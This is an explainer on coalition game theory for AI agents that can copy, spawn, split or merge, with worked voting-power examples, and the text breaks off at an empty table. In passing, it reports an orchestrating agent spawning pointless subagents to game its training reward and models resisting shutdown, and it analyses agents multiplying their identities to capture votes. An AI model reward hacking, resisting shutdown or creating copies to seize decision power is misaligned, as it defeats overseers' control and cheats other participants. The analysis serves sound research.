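# Coalition formation among AI agents that can be copied, merged or spawned

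## Copying, merging and spawning, and the basic theory of coalitions

A coalition is a group of players who agree to act together. The theory of coalition formation, a branch of game theory, covers which groups will form and how their members will divide what they gain by joining. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the gains in 1953, and a year later he and Martin Shubik turned it into a measure of voting power, which researchers have since applied to bodies such as the European Union's Council of Ministers and the International Monetary Fund.

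Standard models of coalition formation assume a fixed list of players, each a single person, party or state that remains a single player until the bargaining ends. This assumption fits AI agents poorly. An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a neural network trained on text) works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Whoever runs one agent can usually run two, and some agents can start others. The list of players can therefore change during bargaining, and a result about three players may no longer hold once one of them has become five.

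### Four ways to change the list

An *instance* is one running agent, with its own memory and context (the text it is working from). *Copying* means starting another instance with the same model and goals as an existing one. *Spawning* means starting a new agent, not necessarily a copy, to do part of a task. An *identity* is an account or name that a voting or payment rule counts as one participant, and *splitting* means dividing a fixed total of votes or resources among several identities. Splitting needs no new agent, since one instance can hold several accounts. *Merging* means replacing two or more agents with one that acts for all of them, an arrangement that none of the parties can undo alone.

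*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on the legal problem of telling AI agents apart, lists three things that can be copied: the model alone, the model with its standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. Developers already sell more than one of these. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, an ordinary subagent has its own context and starts without the conversation history, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a "forked" subagent, which inherits the whole conversation, and a command that copies an entire session into a second one that runs alongside the first. *Fork Subagent Design*, from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a similar fork, in which the new agent takes over its parent's history, instructions and tools and then receives its own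 assignment. The copied session is the clearest case of copying on the market. A forked subagent is something of a hybrid of copying and spawning, because it starts with its parent's whole conversation but is assigned only one piece of the work.

Spawning has grown quickly in 2026, at least by the developers' own figures. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released a system in January in which one directing agent could run up to 100 subagents at once (*Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*). By April the limit was 300, with more than 4,000 tool calls in a single task, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. Claude Code can run a script that starts dozens to hundreds of agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* sets the limit at 16 agents at a time by default, up to 256 if the user raises the setting, and 1,000 in total per run.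 Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how the programmer Jarred Sumner used such scripts to translate Bun, a large software project, into another programming language, with hundreds of agents working in parallel and two reviewers on each file. The largest figure comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 8 September the company announced a solution to a famous open problem about fluid motion and said that a group of about 10,000 agents running concurrently had found it.

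Most of these numbers are upper limits or come from demonstrations, and Anthropic's default guideline for a workflow is fewer than ten agents. For coalition theory, it matters more that the agents in each example work for one user or one company, so they divide labour and do not bargain over who gets what. Still, a vote that counts heads gives agents a reason to create more agents, and Moonshot AI encountered a small version of this problem during training. A directing agent rewarded for working in parallel can start many subagents on meaningless subtasks just to raise its score, so the company also rewarded the share of subtasks that the subagents completed.

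None of these products offers merging. OpenAI's agents could communicate only within their own group. After some time, the researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings and add them to new prompts. Doing so pooled the groups' information but gave no agent the authority to act for the others.

Engineers can also combine two models by blending their parameters, the numbers set during training (also called "weights", but unrelated to voting weights). This produces a third model but does not merge the interests of the parties using the original two. Suppose two firms each have an agent running on one of the original models. After the blending, both agents can keep running, both firms still have their own money and votes, and neither has promised to accept what the new model does. Blending also doesn't guarantee that the new model will pursue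 a compromise both firms would have agreed to. A merger that combines both sides' goals is so far only a proposal.

### What a new name brings with it

Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, studied players who split their votes between themselves and a fake second participant, leaving the total unchanged. A human example is a political party that splits in two before an election and divides its supporters between the halves. They add that the trick is almost impossible to detect in open, anonymous settings such as the internet.

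Copying gains an agent votes if each member gets one vote, but not if the copies must share the agent's existing votes. For example, in a committee of three that decides by majority, each member has one vote. If one member makes two copies of itself and the committee admits them, that member controls three of the five votes, which is a majority. If the member instead has 4 votes out of a fixed total of 9, with 5 needed to win, it might split them 2, 1 and 1 between itself and its two copies. They still add up to 4, so the member still cannot win alone.

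Creating new agents can divide one resource while adding to another. All the agents in a Claude Code workflow draw on the same subscription, so ten copies on a fixed budget get on average a tenth of the computing time each, and their owner has no more than before. But if each agent gets one vote, the same ten copies have ten votes. Much of the effect on coalitions depends on this difference, and one can usually tell from the rules whether a new identity receives a new vote or payment, or only a share of what its maker already held.

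### Games, the core and the Shapley value

A *coalition game* consists of a set of players and a function v that gives the total value v(S) the members of any coalition S can secure by working together. Suppose firm A can earn 10 alone, firm B 20 alone, and the two together 50. Then v(A) = 10, v(B) = 20 and v(A, B) = 50, so cooperation adds 50 − (10 + 20) = 20.

The *core* is the set of divisions of the total that no coalition can improve on for itself. In the example, it contains every division of the 50 that gives A at least 10 and B at least 20. An even split is in the core, since 25 is more than either firm earns alone. A division of 5 to A and 45 to B is not, because A would earn more alone.

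The core often contains many divisions, and sometimes none. The *Shapley value* always picks exactly one. Let the players arrive one after another, pay each the amount by which its arrival raises the value of the group, and average over all possible orders of arrival. Firm A adds 10 if it comes first and 50 − 20 = 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (10 + 30)/2 = 20. Firm B gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30. For n players the formula is

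φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and P stands for the players who arrive before player i.

The formula gives equal amounts to any two players who would add the same to every coalition of the others, and it gives nothing to a "dummy", a player who never adds anything to a coalition. Both properties matter a good deal once players can multiply. They apply to the players as listed, so the formula treats two listed players with the same owner exactly as it would treat two unrelated players.

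Voting fits into the same framework. In a *weighted voting game*, each player has a *weight*, the number of votes it holds, and the *quota* is the number of votes a coalition needs to win. A coalition whose total weight is at least the quota is a *winning coalition* and has value 1; every other coalition has value 0. A *minimal winning coalition* is a winning coalition that would lose if any one member left. The Shapley value of such a game is called the *Shapley-Shubik index*. A player's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which the player is pivotal, meaning that its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

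### A council with 4, 3 and 2 votes

Consider a council in which A has 4 votes, B has 3 and C has 2, and a proposal needs 5. In the usual notation, with the quota first, this is [5; 4, 3, 2]. Nobody can win alone. Any two members can:

- A and B have 4 + 3 = 7 votes.
- A and C have 4 + 2 = 6 votes.
- B and C have 3 + 2 = 5 votes.

All three pairs are minimal winning coalitions. The full council, with 9 votes, also wins but is not minimal, because any one member could leave without changing the result.

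If the members arrive one at a time, the first never has 5 votes and the first two together always do, so the second to arrive is always pivotal. Each member comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley-Shubik index of 2/6 = 1/3, although A has twice as many votes as C. The Banzhaf index, a common alternative, counts coalitions instead of orders and gives the same answer. Each member can turn two losing coalitions into winning ones, so each has an index of 2/(2 + 2 + 2) = 1/3.

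John Banzhaf introduced the Banzhaf index in 1965, eleven years after the Shapley-Shubik index, the other standard measure of voting power.

The quota matters as much here as the votes. If the quota rises from 5 to 6 while the votes stay the same, B and C can no longer win together. A is then pivotal in the four of six orders where it does not arrive first, so its index rises to 2/3, while those of B and C fall to 1/6 each.

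Suppose the winning coalition in the original council can divide a prize of 90. The Shapley value gives each member 30. But A and B could shut out C and take 45 each, C could then offer A 50 and keep 40, and so on without end. The core is empty because a stable division would have to give every pair at least 90. Adding up the three conditions counts every member twice, so the three members together would need at least 270/2 = 135, and there are only 90. With the quota at 6, the core contains only the division in which A takes all 90, while the Shapley value still gives B and C 15 each. The core identifies divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving, while the Shapley value measures average contributions. Neither predicts which coalition will form, which requires a bargaining procedure.

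### How many players are there?

In the council the answer is obviously three. With AI agents the answer depends on whether one counts instances, identities or controllers. A *controller* is the person, firm or agent whose goals a set of identities serves.

| Situation | Instances | Identities | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent votes through five accounts | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Ten copies of an agent share one account | 10 | 1 | 1 |
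| A committee of three agents with separate owners, after one agent has added two copies as members | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The number of running instances can change from minute to minute. The instances themselves may also change, as when OpenAI moved its agents to a newer version of the model in the middle of the Navier–Stokes effort. Voting and payment rules operate on identities, and the Shapley value treats each identity as a player unless someone supplies better information. Gains and losses ultimately go to the controllers, but an account name may not reveal who they are.

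Researchers choose among these counts according to their purpose. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical model of how populations of agents might grow, counts a directing agent and its internal subagents as one unit when they act as one system. Arbel and his co-authors imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to repair a slow internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. They would decide by looking at goals, which they illustrate with a pair of twins. If each twin cares only about herself, there are two agents, and punishing one does not deter the other. If both are content whenever either gets what she wants, punishing only one is useless, and the pair has to be treated as a single agent.

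A *clan* is a set of copies that pursue one shared goal and act together. For most questions about coalitions, a clan counts as one player. Whether copies form a clan depends on the kind of goal they have. If an agent wants a certain user to get help, no matter from whom, its goal is *non-indexical*, meaning that it concerns the state of the world and doesn't refer to the agent who holds it. Copies of that agent share the goal fully. But if an agent wants to be the one who helps, its copies are rivals even though their goals are worded identically, because each copy wants to be the helper itself.

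Evidence on how current models behave is limited. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that a machine was hosting their only copy and that they would never run again if it shut down. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. That may be right, but the added warning also made the shutdown sound more final, which could increase resistance even in a model that has no regard for its copies. A model that minds shutdown less when a copy survives might also still compete with that copy for a vote or a payment.

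## Three players of unequal strength, one of whom can copy itself

In the council with 4, 3 and 2 votes, any two members can outvote the third. The core is empty and the Shapley value is the same for all three, so neither predicts which pair will form. Between 1956 and 1962, the sociologists Theodore Caplow and William Gamson and the political scientist William Riker each offered reasons to expect some coalitions rather than others. If C, the weakest member, can start copies of itself that each bring two new votes, its first copies either make no difference or lead the others to exclude it from the winning coalition, depending on how they choose their partners.

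### Three predictions

Caplow assumed that each person in a group of three wants to control the others. The stronger partner in a coalition controls the weaker one, and both control the person left outside. Everyone prefers controlling two people to one, and one to none. B therefore has no reason to join A, because it would control only C while A controlled it. With C as its partner, B would control both of the others. C would be the junior partner in either coalition, so it has no preference between A and B, and A would welcome either partner. Caplow concluded that C would be in the winning coalition, with A or with B. The common summary of his theory, "the weak combine against the strong", overstates his claim for these weights, because he also allowed A and C to combine.

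*On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) quantifies the argument by counting who controls whom in each coalition and giving each player its share of the total. In AB, A controls two players and B controls one, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. In BC, B gets 2/3 and C gets 1/3. In AC, A gets 2/3 and C gets 1/3. AB is unstable because B and C would both do better together. AC and BC are both stable because any rival pair would include someone who gains nothing by switching.

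Gamson's theory does predict whether AC or BC will form. He thought people expect a coalition to share its winnings in proportion to the resources each member brings, an expectation he called the parity norm. With a prize of 90, C's two votes would earn it 2/5 of the prize, or 36, alongside B, but only 2/6, or 30, alongside A. B would get 54 with C and about 39 with A. B and C therefore choose each other. In general, players look for the "cheapest winning coalition", the one with the fewest votes that still wins, because their own votes make up the largest possible share of it. Gamson tested this on groups of five men who played committee chairmen at a political convention, with votes and jobs to trade. *Temporary Coalitions in the Process of Coalition Formation* (Preston, 1964) reports that they made the choices he expected significantly often.

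Riker's "size principle", from *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), is less specific about partners. It applies when one side wins only what the other loses and the players know what they need to win. Only minimal winning coalitions should then form, because any member a coalition could win without would take a share of the same prize. In the council, this rules out an alliance of all three but leaves all three pairs possible.

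### The board game

W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff ran the best-known test in 1957, with 30 groups of three men. Each player had a counter at the start of a track of 67 spaces and received a weight at random. When the experimenter threw a die, all three players moved at once, each by the number on the die multiplied by his weight. A player with a weight of 4 therefore always beat a player with a weight of 3. Any two players could form an alliance at any time. Allies shared one counter with their combined weight and had to agree on how to divide the 100-point prize. Once the players had settled their alliances, the weights determined the winner, and Preston notes that the experimenter rarely bothered to throw the die.

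Each group played three games with each of six sets of weights, so 90 games used the weights 4, 3 and 2. Cole (1970), in *Uelative Conflict* (his own word for a duel among several people), reports that B and C formed 59 alliances in those games, A and C formed 20, and A and B formed 9.

If all pairs had been equally attractive, each would have formed about 29 times. Caplow's theory covers 79 of the 88 alliances but does not explain why C allied with B three times as often as with A, whereas Gamson's theory does. The stronger partner also tended to get the larger share of the points, as the parity norm suggests.

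Harold Kelley and A. John Arrowood objected in 1960 that the players had misread the game. In the board game, the weights matter only because they determine who can beat whom, and with 4, 3 and 2 any pair beats the remaining player. Murnighan (1983), in *Coalitions in Decision Making Groups*, makes the same point about votes. A committee with votes of 4, 3 and 2 has the same structure as one with 2, 2 and 1, because any two members form a majority in either. A player with 4 who demands more than half of the prize therefore gives the other two a reason to form a coalition without them.

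Kelley and Arrowood didn't expect people to see this at once, so they let their groups learn by playing 20 games with only the weights 4, 3 and 2. As they had predicted, later games came closer than early ones to the game-theoretic result, in which all pairs are equally likely. They concluded that experience removed the mistake.

Vinacke (1963) reports in *Intra-Group Power Relations, Strategy, and Decisions in Inter-Triad Competition* that they also found B and C especially likely to ally when a player's weight earned him something directly. To illustrate the reason, Vinacke supposes that A, B and C are guaranteed 4, 3 and 2 points and can bargain over a bonus of two more. If B and C split the bonus equally, B draws level with A at 4 and C reaches 3. Here the weights are real differences in wealth, so it is not a mistake to treat them as important.

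It is less clear who was making the mistake in the original game. Wilke and Mulder (1971), in *Coalition formation on the gameboard*, examined the same weights and found that A misjudged his power no more than B or C did, although earlier authors had assumed that A in particular overrated his position.

### Testing the parity norm directly

Cole tried to isolate Gamson's explanation by specifying in advance how allies would divide the prize. Some groups had to divide an alliance's winnings in proportion to strength, and others equally. His subjects fought a three-way duel in which each player began with 20 points and could remove a fixed number of points from one opponent each round. Cole used six sets of these numbers, and his counts in the table come from the three sets in which the players were unequal but any two could defeat the third: 7, 6 and 5; 8, 6 and 4; and 9, 6 and 3.

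| Experiment and division rule | AB | AC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinacke and Arkoff, partners bargained over the division | 9 | 20 | 59 |
| Cole, division in proportion to strength | 3 | 3 | 147 |
| Cole, equal division | 42 | 28 | 75 |

When the rules guaranteed proportional shares, almost every alliance was between B and C. In the board game, only two thirds of alliances were between B and C, so Cole inferred that Vinacke and Arkoff's players had not firmly expected proportional shares. The last row is also a problem for Gamson's theory, because B and C formed about half of the alliances even though an equal division gave them no more to gain from each other than from A. Cole suggested that players may have paired with whoever had the number nearest their own. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, because Cole had only eight groups of three spread over four sets of alliance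 rules, and the same people played repeatedly.

The preference for weak partners also depended on alliances being permanent. Preston had 40 groups play 30 games each under rules that let partners break an alliance during a game. Most alliances held anyway, but players began by choosing the stronger of their two opponents. Groups with competitive instructions kept doing so, while those with cooperative instructions gradually shifted to weaker partners. Yet players who chose the weaker opponent scored higher.

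### Coalitions with more members than they need

Governments often break the size principle. Michael Laver and Norman Schofield, in *Multiparty Government* (1990), studied western European cabinets formed between 1945 and 1987. Where no party had a majority, about two fifths of the cabinets were minimal winning coalitions. About a quarter included at least one party they did not need for a majority, and the rest were minority cabinets. Riker had allowed for some oversized coalitions, since leaders who are unsure how many votes they can count on may recruit a few extra. Parties also care about policy, and an additional partner who wants the same policy requires fewer concessions than one who only wants ministries.

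Small groups can behave the same way when they face a common opponent. In his 1963 study, Vinacke had 40 groups of three compete for money, one group against another. The winning group divided half of its 100 points by weight and voted on the other half, with each member's votes equal to his or her weight. The weights were 4, 3 and 2, so any two members could have outvoted the third and kept all 50 of those points. Most groups instead reached three-way agreements in more than half of their games. In the earlier board game, only two of 30 male groups had ever done so.

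### C starts making copies

Now suppose C runs k instances with two votes each, and the quota is a majority of all votes, recalculated whenever the total changes. C's instances form a clan and vote together. C gains votes with every copy, unlike a member who splits a fixed number of votes among several identities.

The table shows C with one to four instances. The entries for Gamson's theory assume that the winning coalition with the fewest votes forms and divides the prize of 90 in proportion to its members' votes. If two coalitions tie for the fewest votes, a coin toss decides which one forms.

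| Instances of C | Votes of A, B, C | Quota | AB | AC | BC | Cheapest winning coalition | C's expected prize (Gamson) | C's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | BC | 36 | 30 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | AB or BC | 26 | 30 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 6 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 9 | AB | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 8 | 8 | 7 (loses) | 12 | 11 | C alone | 90 | 90 |

As long as C has no more than three instances, any two players can win together and nobody can win alone. C's Shapley value therefore stays at 30, and a player who understands the game as Kelley and Arrowood did would see no change. But under the parity norm, C's extra votes entitle it to a larger share, which makes it a less attractive partner. B would get 54 with the original C but only 30 with three instances of it, while A offers B about 39. A also does better with B, where it gets about 51, than with the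 three instances of C, where it would get 36. A and B therefore form a coalition, and C gets nothing. A fourth instance would give C 8 of the 15 votes, enough to win without a partner.

Caplow's theory gives a milder result, in which a third instance may cause C to lose its place in the coalition but doesn't have to. With two instances, C is as strong as A, and both want B, the weakest player, as a partner. With three, C is the strongest and B is still the weakest, so Caplow would expect either AB or BC.

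The closest experimental evidence comes from Sheldon Stryker and George Psathas, whose work Preston describes. They gave two players a weight of 6 each and varied the weight of the third between 1, 3 and 5. In every version, any two players could win together. The weak player got into about as many coalitions at 5 as at 1, and there was some evidence, which the experimenters called "not clear-cut", that his share of the prize grew. That fits Gamson's theory, since the weak player was always the partner who would expect the smallest share. The experiment didn't test a case like C at three instances, where the player who was weakest becomes stronger than either of the others.

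C's danger therefore depends on whether A and B look at its vote total or at the coalitions it can form. Kelley and Arrowood's results suggest that inexperienced people look at the vote total and learn with experience to look at the possible coalitions. Language-model agents may do either, and only testing the models can determine which.

C can also avoid the dangerous stage by starting three copies at once. If it adds them one at a time, A and B have a chance to form a binding alliance while they still have a majority, and could then stop the council from admitting more copies. A player with an unbeatable number of votes might not take everything. Vinacke reports that even when one player was stronger than the other two combined, people formed alliances in one sixth to three fifths of games.

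### If the quota stays at 5

Suppose the council's founding document requires five votes to pass a motion, and nobody changes that number as C grows. With two instances, C still can't win alone. With three, it has six votes, but A and B together have seven, so either side can pass a motion. C can award itself the prize, A and B can award it to themselves, and both decisions are valid under the rule.

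In Shenoy's terms, the voting game is no longer "proper". A game is proper if, whenever a coalition can win, the players outside it cannot. A quota of more than half of all votes guarantees this. The quota of 5 was more than half of the original 9 votes, but C's first copy raises the total to 11, so the guarantee no longer holds. The council then avoids contradictory decisions only because C's two instances vote together. If they voted separately, one could join A for 6 votes and the other could join B for 5, and both pairs would win.

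If a council tried to settle such conflicts by letting the later vote override the earlier one, each side would have a reason to wait or to vote again. Expressing the quota as a share of all votes removes the contradiction, but the council then has to set a time for counting the instances. Otherwise C could start new ones between the debate and the vote.

### When everyone can copy

So far only C has made copies. If A and B can do the same, and every new instance receives as many votes as the original, equal copying leaves the players' relative strength unchanged. With k instances each, they have 4k, 3k and 2k votes. Any two still have a majority, no one has a majority alone, and BC is still the winning pair with the fewest votes. All three use resources on extra instances without improving their positions.

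Unequal copying can change the result. With three players and majority rule, there are only two possibilities, leaving aside exact ties: either one player has more votes than the other two combined and wins alone, or any two players can win. If A runs a instances, B runs b and C runs c, then C wins alone when

2c > 4a + 3b.

C therefore needs two instances to match each of A's, and one and a half to match each of B's. The original votes now determine how much power each player gets for its money. C gets less than A or B, but with enough money it can make up the difference.

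If the council instead gives every new instance one vote, whoever starts it, even the exchange rate disappears. Suppose A has the resources to start 30 new instances, B 60 and C 100. They end up with 34, 63 and 102 votes, so C has a majority of the 199, and it hardly matters whether C began with 2 votes or 4.

The players can also spend more on copies than the prize is worth. Under the first rule, each of A's copies brings 4 votes and each of C's brings 2. Suppose each copy costs 10. C starts three copies for 30 and can win the whole 90 alone. A responds with one copy for 10, which gives A and B 11 votes against C's 8. Any pair can now win, and A's Shapley value rises from 0 to 30. C then buys two more copies for 20 to regain its majority, and A buys another to take it away. After one more round of the same purchases, C has spent 70 and A has spent 30, a total of 100 for a prize of 90, though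 each purchase looked worthwhile at the time. B has spent nothing and holds only 3 of the 35 votes, but its Shapley value is still 30 because either rival can win with its help.

### Does another copy dilute the prize?

Riker's argument for small coalitions assumes that every additional member wants something for itself, but copies need not. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that copying an AI with non-indexical goals produces a population of identically motivated agents. This is one of the paper's many tentative propositions, and it concerns what such goals imply rather than how existing systems behave.

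Suppose C wants the council to spend the prize on a hospital. Its copies want the same hospital and none of them needs a personal share, so each extra copy adds votes without adding a claim on the prize. The size principle can still apply to such a coalition, but it limits the number of separate interests rather than the number of agents. Counting agents can therefore make a coalition seem too large when it is not. For example, when C has three instances and the quota is 7, B and the three instances together have 9 votes. The coalition could lose one instance and still win, so it is oversized if each instance counts as a member. But B and C are its only separate interests, and neither can win alone.

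The extra copy may still reduce B's share if the coalition divides the prize in proportion to votes. B gets 3/9 of the prize, or 30, in a coalition with three instances of C, but 3/7, or about 39, with only two, which is exactly what A can offer. C can therefore improve its position by leaving one instance out, since it then ties with A as a partner for B. If B accepts, C's other two instances receive about 51, which they can use for the goal that all three share. An instance with an indexical goal would be less willing to be left out.

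A shared goal also removes one reason for allies to betray each other. In games where the players were unequal and any pair could win, Cole's subjects formed 162 alliances when the rules bound partners until the end of the game, but only 40 when partners could turn on each other after eliminating the third player. Copies that care only about the hospital have no reason to betray each other over who gets the money, although they could still disagree about how best to build it.

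If each copy wants its own share, the copies can become rivals. In the council with four instances of C, the quota is 8. Acting as a clan, the instances hold 8 votes and can keep all 90, or 22.5 each if they divide it equally. But if they bargain separately, A can offer two of them 30 each and keep 30, since its 4 votes and their 4 meet the quota. Those two gain by accepting, and the other two get nothing. The controller of the four instances therefore no longer has a reliable majority.

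Experiments with the "apex game" show how hard it can be for several weak players to stay united. In the five-player version, the apex has 3 votes, four weak players have 1 each, and a coalition needs 4 to win. The apex needs only one weak player to join it, while the weak players can beat it only if all four unite. For a prize of 100, Murnighan gives Shapley values of 60 for the apex and 10 for each weak player. If the weak players were a clan, they would have 4 of the 7 votes and could take the entire 100.

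People in the weak positions seldom united. Oliver (1980), in *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game*, compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting although all would do better by cooperating. A weak player who holds out for unity gets nothing if another makes a deal with the apex player first. In Oliver's ordinary condition, the weak players united 20% of the time. When she added a way to penalise players who didn't cooperate, the figure rose to 62%. Communication may also help. Murnighan let groups of master's students bargain face to face, and found that the strongest players got less because the weak players could communicate and because of social pressure.

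The controller of rival copies might hold them together with a similar penalty, for instance by threatening to shut down any copy that makes a separate deal. Oliver points out that penalties take few resources when a group needs everyone's cooperation, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. The threat would work only on copies that mind being shut down, and a copy that expected to collect its share before being shut down might still accept A's offer.

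## A council with weighted votes whose members can split or merge

Copying strengthened C because every copy brought two new votes. Suppose the council now fixes the total at 9 votes. C can still appear under several names, but it has to divide its two votes among them. Members can also merge by pooling their votes under one name. Splitting and merging leave the total unchanged but change the standard measures of voting power, which treat every name as a separate player. Computer scientists call splitting votes among several names *false-name manipulation*. It is profitable whenever a council distributes money according to a power index and the names' indices add up to more than the original member's index.

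### Counting orders and counting coalitions

The Shapley-Shubik index counts orders of arrival, while the Banzhaf index counts coalitions. Let ηᵢ be the number of losing coalitions that would win if member i joined them. The Banzhaf index is i's share of all such cases:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ).

The two indices give the same values for the original council but differ at a quota of 6. A can turn three losing coalitions into winning ones (B alone, C alone, and B with C), while B and C can each do so only by joining A. A's Banzhaf index is therefore 3/5, but its Shapley-Shubik index is 2/3. They differ because B and C can arrive before A in two orders, which the Shapley-Shubik index counts separately and the Banzhaf index counts as one coalition.

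A variant called the probabilistic Banzhaf index divides ηᵢ by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of coalitions the other members could form. This gives the chance that i's vote decides the outcome if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. These chances usually don't add up to 1, so they are less suitable for dividing a prize.

### Every way to split 4, 3 and 2

If C splits its votes equally between two names, the council becomes [5; 4, 3, 1, 1]. A can still win with any one partner, since 4 + 1 = 5. B now needs either A or both halves of C. A is pivotal whenever it arrives second or third out of four, so its index rises to 1/2. The other three names are interchangeable, so each gets 1/6. C's two halves together still have 1/3, and B has lost 1/6 to A.

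The table lists every split into whole votes and shows how the council would divide a prize of 90 by the Shapley-Shubik index.

| Who splits, and how | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A into 3 + 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A into 2 + 2 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| A into 2 + 1 + 1 | 33 | 36 | 21 |
| A into 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| B into 2 + 1 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| B into 1 + 1 + 1 | 54 | 27 | 9 |
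| C into 1 + 1 | 45 | 15 | 30 |

No member gains by splitting in two, and the Banzhaf index gives the same figures for all the two-way splits. But most of these splits move money between the other two members. When A splits into 2 + 2, B's index rises to 1/2 and C's falls to 1/6. When C splits, it loses nothing and A gains 15, so A could pay C to split. B could likewise pay A to split.

If members can split into more than two names, A can gain by splitting alone, while B only hurts itself. If all three members split into single votes, every vote would have the same index, and A, B and C would get 40, 30 and 20, in proportion to their votes. That arrangement would not be stable either, because A could get 60 by reuniting its four votes while the other five stayed separate.

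### One vote on the quota

With a quota of 9, a decision needs every member's vote. If C splits, the council has four members who can each block a decision, so the combined index of C's halves is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for C before the split. With a quota of 8, the original council still needs all three members, since A and B have only 7 votes together. But if C splits, A and B need only one of its halves, so C's combined index falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

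Both results are as extreme as a two-way split can produce in a council of three. Aziz and colleagues prove that in a council of n members, splitting into two names multiplies a member's Shapley-Shubik index by at least 2/(n + 1) and at most 2n/(n + 1). If all n members have two votes each, the change reaches the upper limit when the quota is 2n and the lower limit when it is 2n − 1. In a council of 100, a split can almost double a member's index or cut it to about a fiftieth.

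The lower limit comes from counting orders. If the undivided member is pivotal in an order and its two halves take its place, one directly after the other, then one of the halves is pivotal whichever goes first. Each such order therefore yields at least two new orders in which a half is pivotal. The enlarged council has n + 1 times as many orders, which gives the factor 2/(n + 1).

To find the upper limit, we line up the other n − 1 members, which leaves n gaps. A half can be pivotal in a gap only if the undivided member would have been pivotal there. There are 2 ways to place both halves in that gap, and 2(n − 1) ways to place one there and the other elsewhere. Each old order in which the undivided member was pivotal therefore yields at most 2n new orders in which a half is pivotal.

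For the Banzhaf index, Aziz and colleagues prove that a two-way split can at most double a member's share and can't reduce it to less than 1/n of what it was. The increase is close to this upper limit in a large council of n members with a quota of n, where one member has two votes and the rest have one each. With n = 100, the two-vote member can turn 100 losing coalitions into winning ones and each of the others can do so with 98, so the second vote adds almost no power. By splitting, the member becomes two of 101 equal members, and its share rises from about 1.02% to 1.98%. Its share under the Shapley-Shubik index was already 2%, so the same split slightly lowers it. The difference is clearer with five members, where the split lowers the Shapley-Shubik index from 2/5 to 1/3 but raises the Banzhaf index from 5/17 to 1/3.

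Splitting can also cause large losses, although it is unclear whether any council reaches the lower limit of 1/n. Suppose one member has 200 votes, 99 others have one each, and the quota is 150. The large member can win alone, so its Banzhaf index is 1. If it splits into two names with 100 votes each, neither can win alone, and their combined index is about 0.2.

Using more names can also do the splitter more harm. In a council with votes of 5 and 5 and a quota of 6, each member has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/2. If one of them splits into five single votes, the other needs just one of the five and is pivotal unless it arrives first, so the splitter's total falls to 1/6. Splitting in two is also harmful. The two halves hold only 5 votes between them, so they can't win without the other member, and their total is 1/3. Aziz and colleagues use this example to contrast the two splits, but they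 mistakenly say that the two-way split helps.

### Merging and annexation

In the original council with a quota of 5, B and C can merge into a single member with 5 votes. This member can pass a decision alone, so the pair's combined index rises from 2/3 to 1. Under a quota of 9, the same merger lowers their combined index from 2/3 to 1/2, because two members who could each block a decision have become one.

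The quota also matters between these extremes. At a quota of 6, the merged member and A need each other, so each has 1/2. B and C had only 1/6 each before, so the merger still helps them. At a quota of 7, where C on its own is a dummy, B and C together have 1/2 both before and after the merger.

Members that merge have to agree on how to share the result. *Annexation* avoids that problem, since one member takes over another's votes. It is profitable if the enlarged member has a higher index than the annexer had alone. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for a merger, where the new index must exceed the sum of the two old ones. In the unanimous council, B raises its index from 1/3 to 1/2 by annexing C, even though a voluntary merger of the two would lower their combined index.

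Annexation never lowers the annexer's Shapley-Shubik index. If the annexer was pivotal in some order of the members, it stays pivotal when the annexed member is removed from that order and its votes are added to the annexer's. The members before the annexer still lack enough votes to win, and the annexer's combined votes are enough to make up the difference.

The Banzhaf index gives no such guarantee. In *The Measurement of Voting Power* (1998), Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover found a council of 13 in which annexation lowers the annexer's index, a result they called the bloc paradox. Aziz and colleagues gave a seven-member example, with votes of 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 11. The largest member can make 33 losing coalitions win, out of 69 such cases for the whole council, so its index is 0.478. After it annexes a member with one vote, its count is 17 out of 36, and its index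 falls to 0.472. The two large members' counts roughly halve because there are fewer coalitions to join, but each remaining small member's count stays at one, so the small members' share of the total grows. Annexing one member can't cut the annexer's Banzhaf index by more than half, and annexing a member at least as large as oneself never cuts it.

A second paradox is that annexing a smaller member can bring more power than annexing a larger one. In a council with votes of 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 9, a three-vote member ends up with more power, as measured by the normalized Banzhaf index, if it annexes the two-vote member than if it annexes the other three-vote member.

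| Target | Council afterwards | Annexer's Banzhaf index | Annexer's Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
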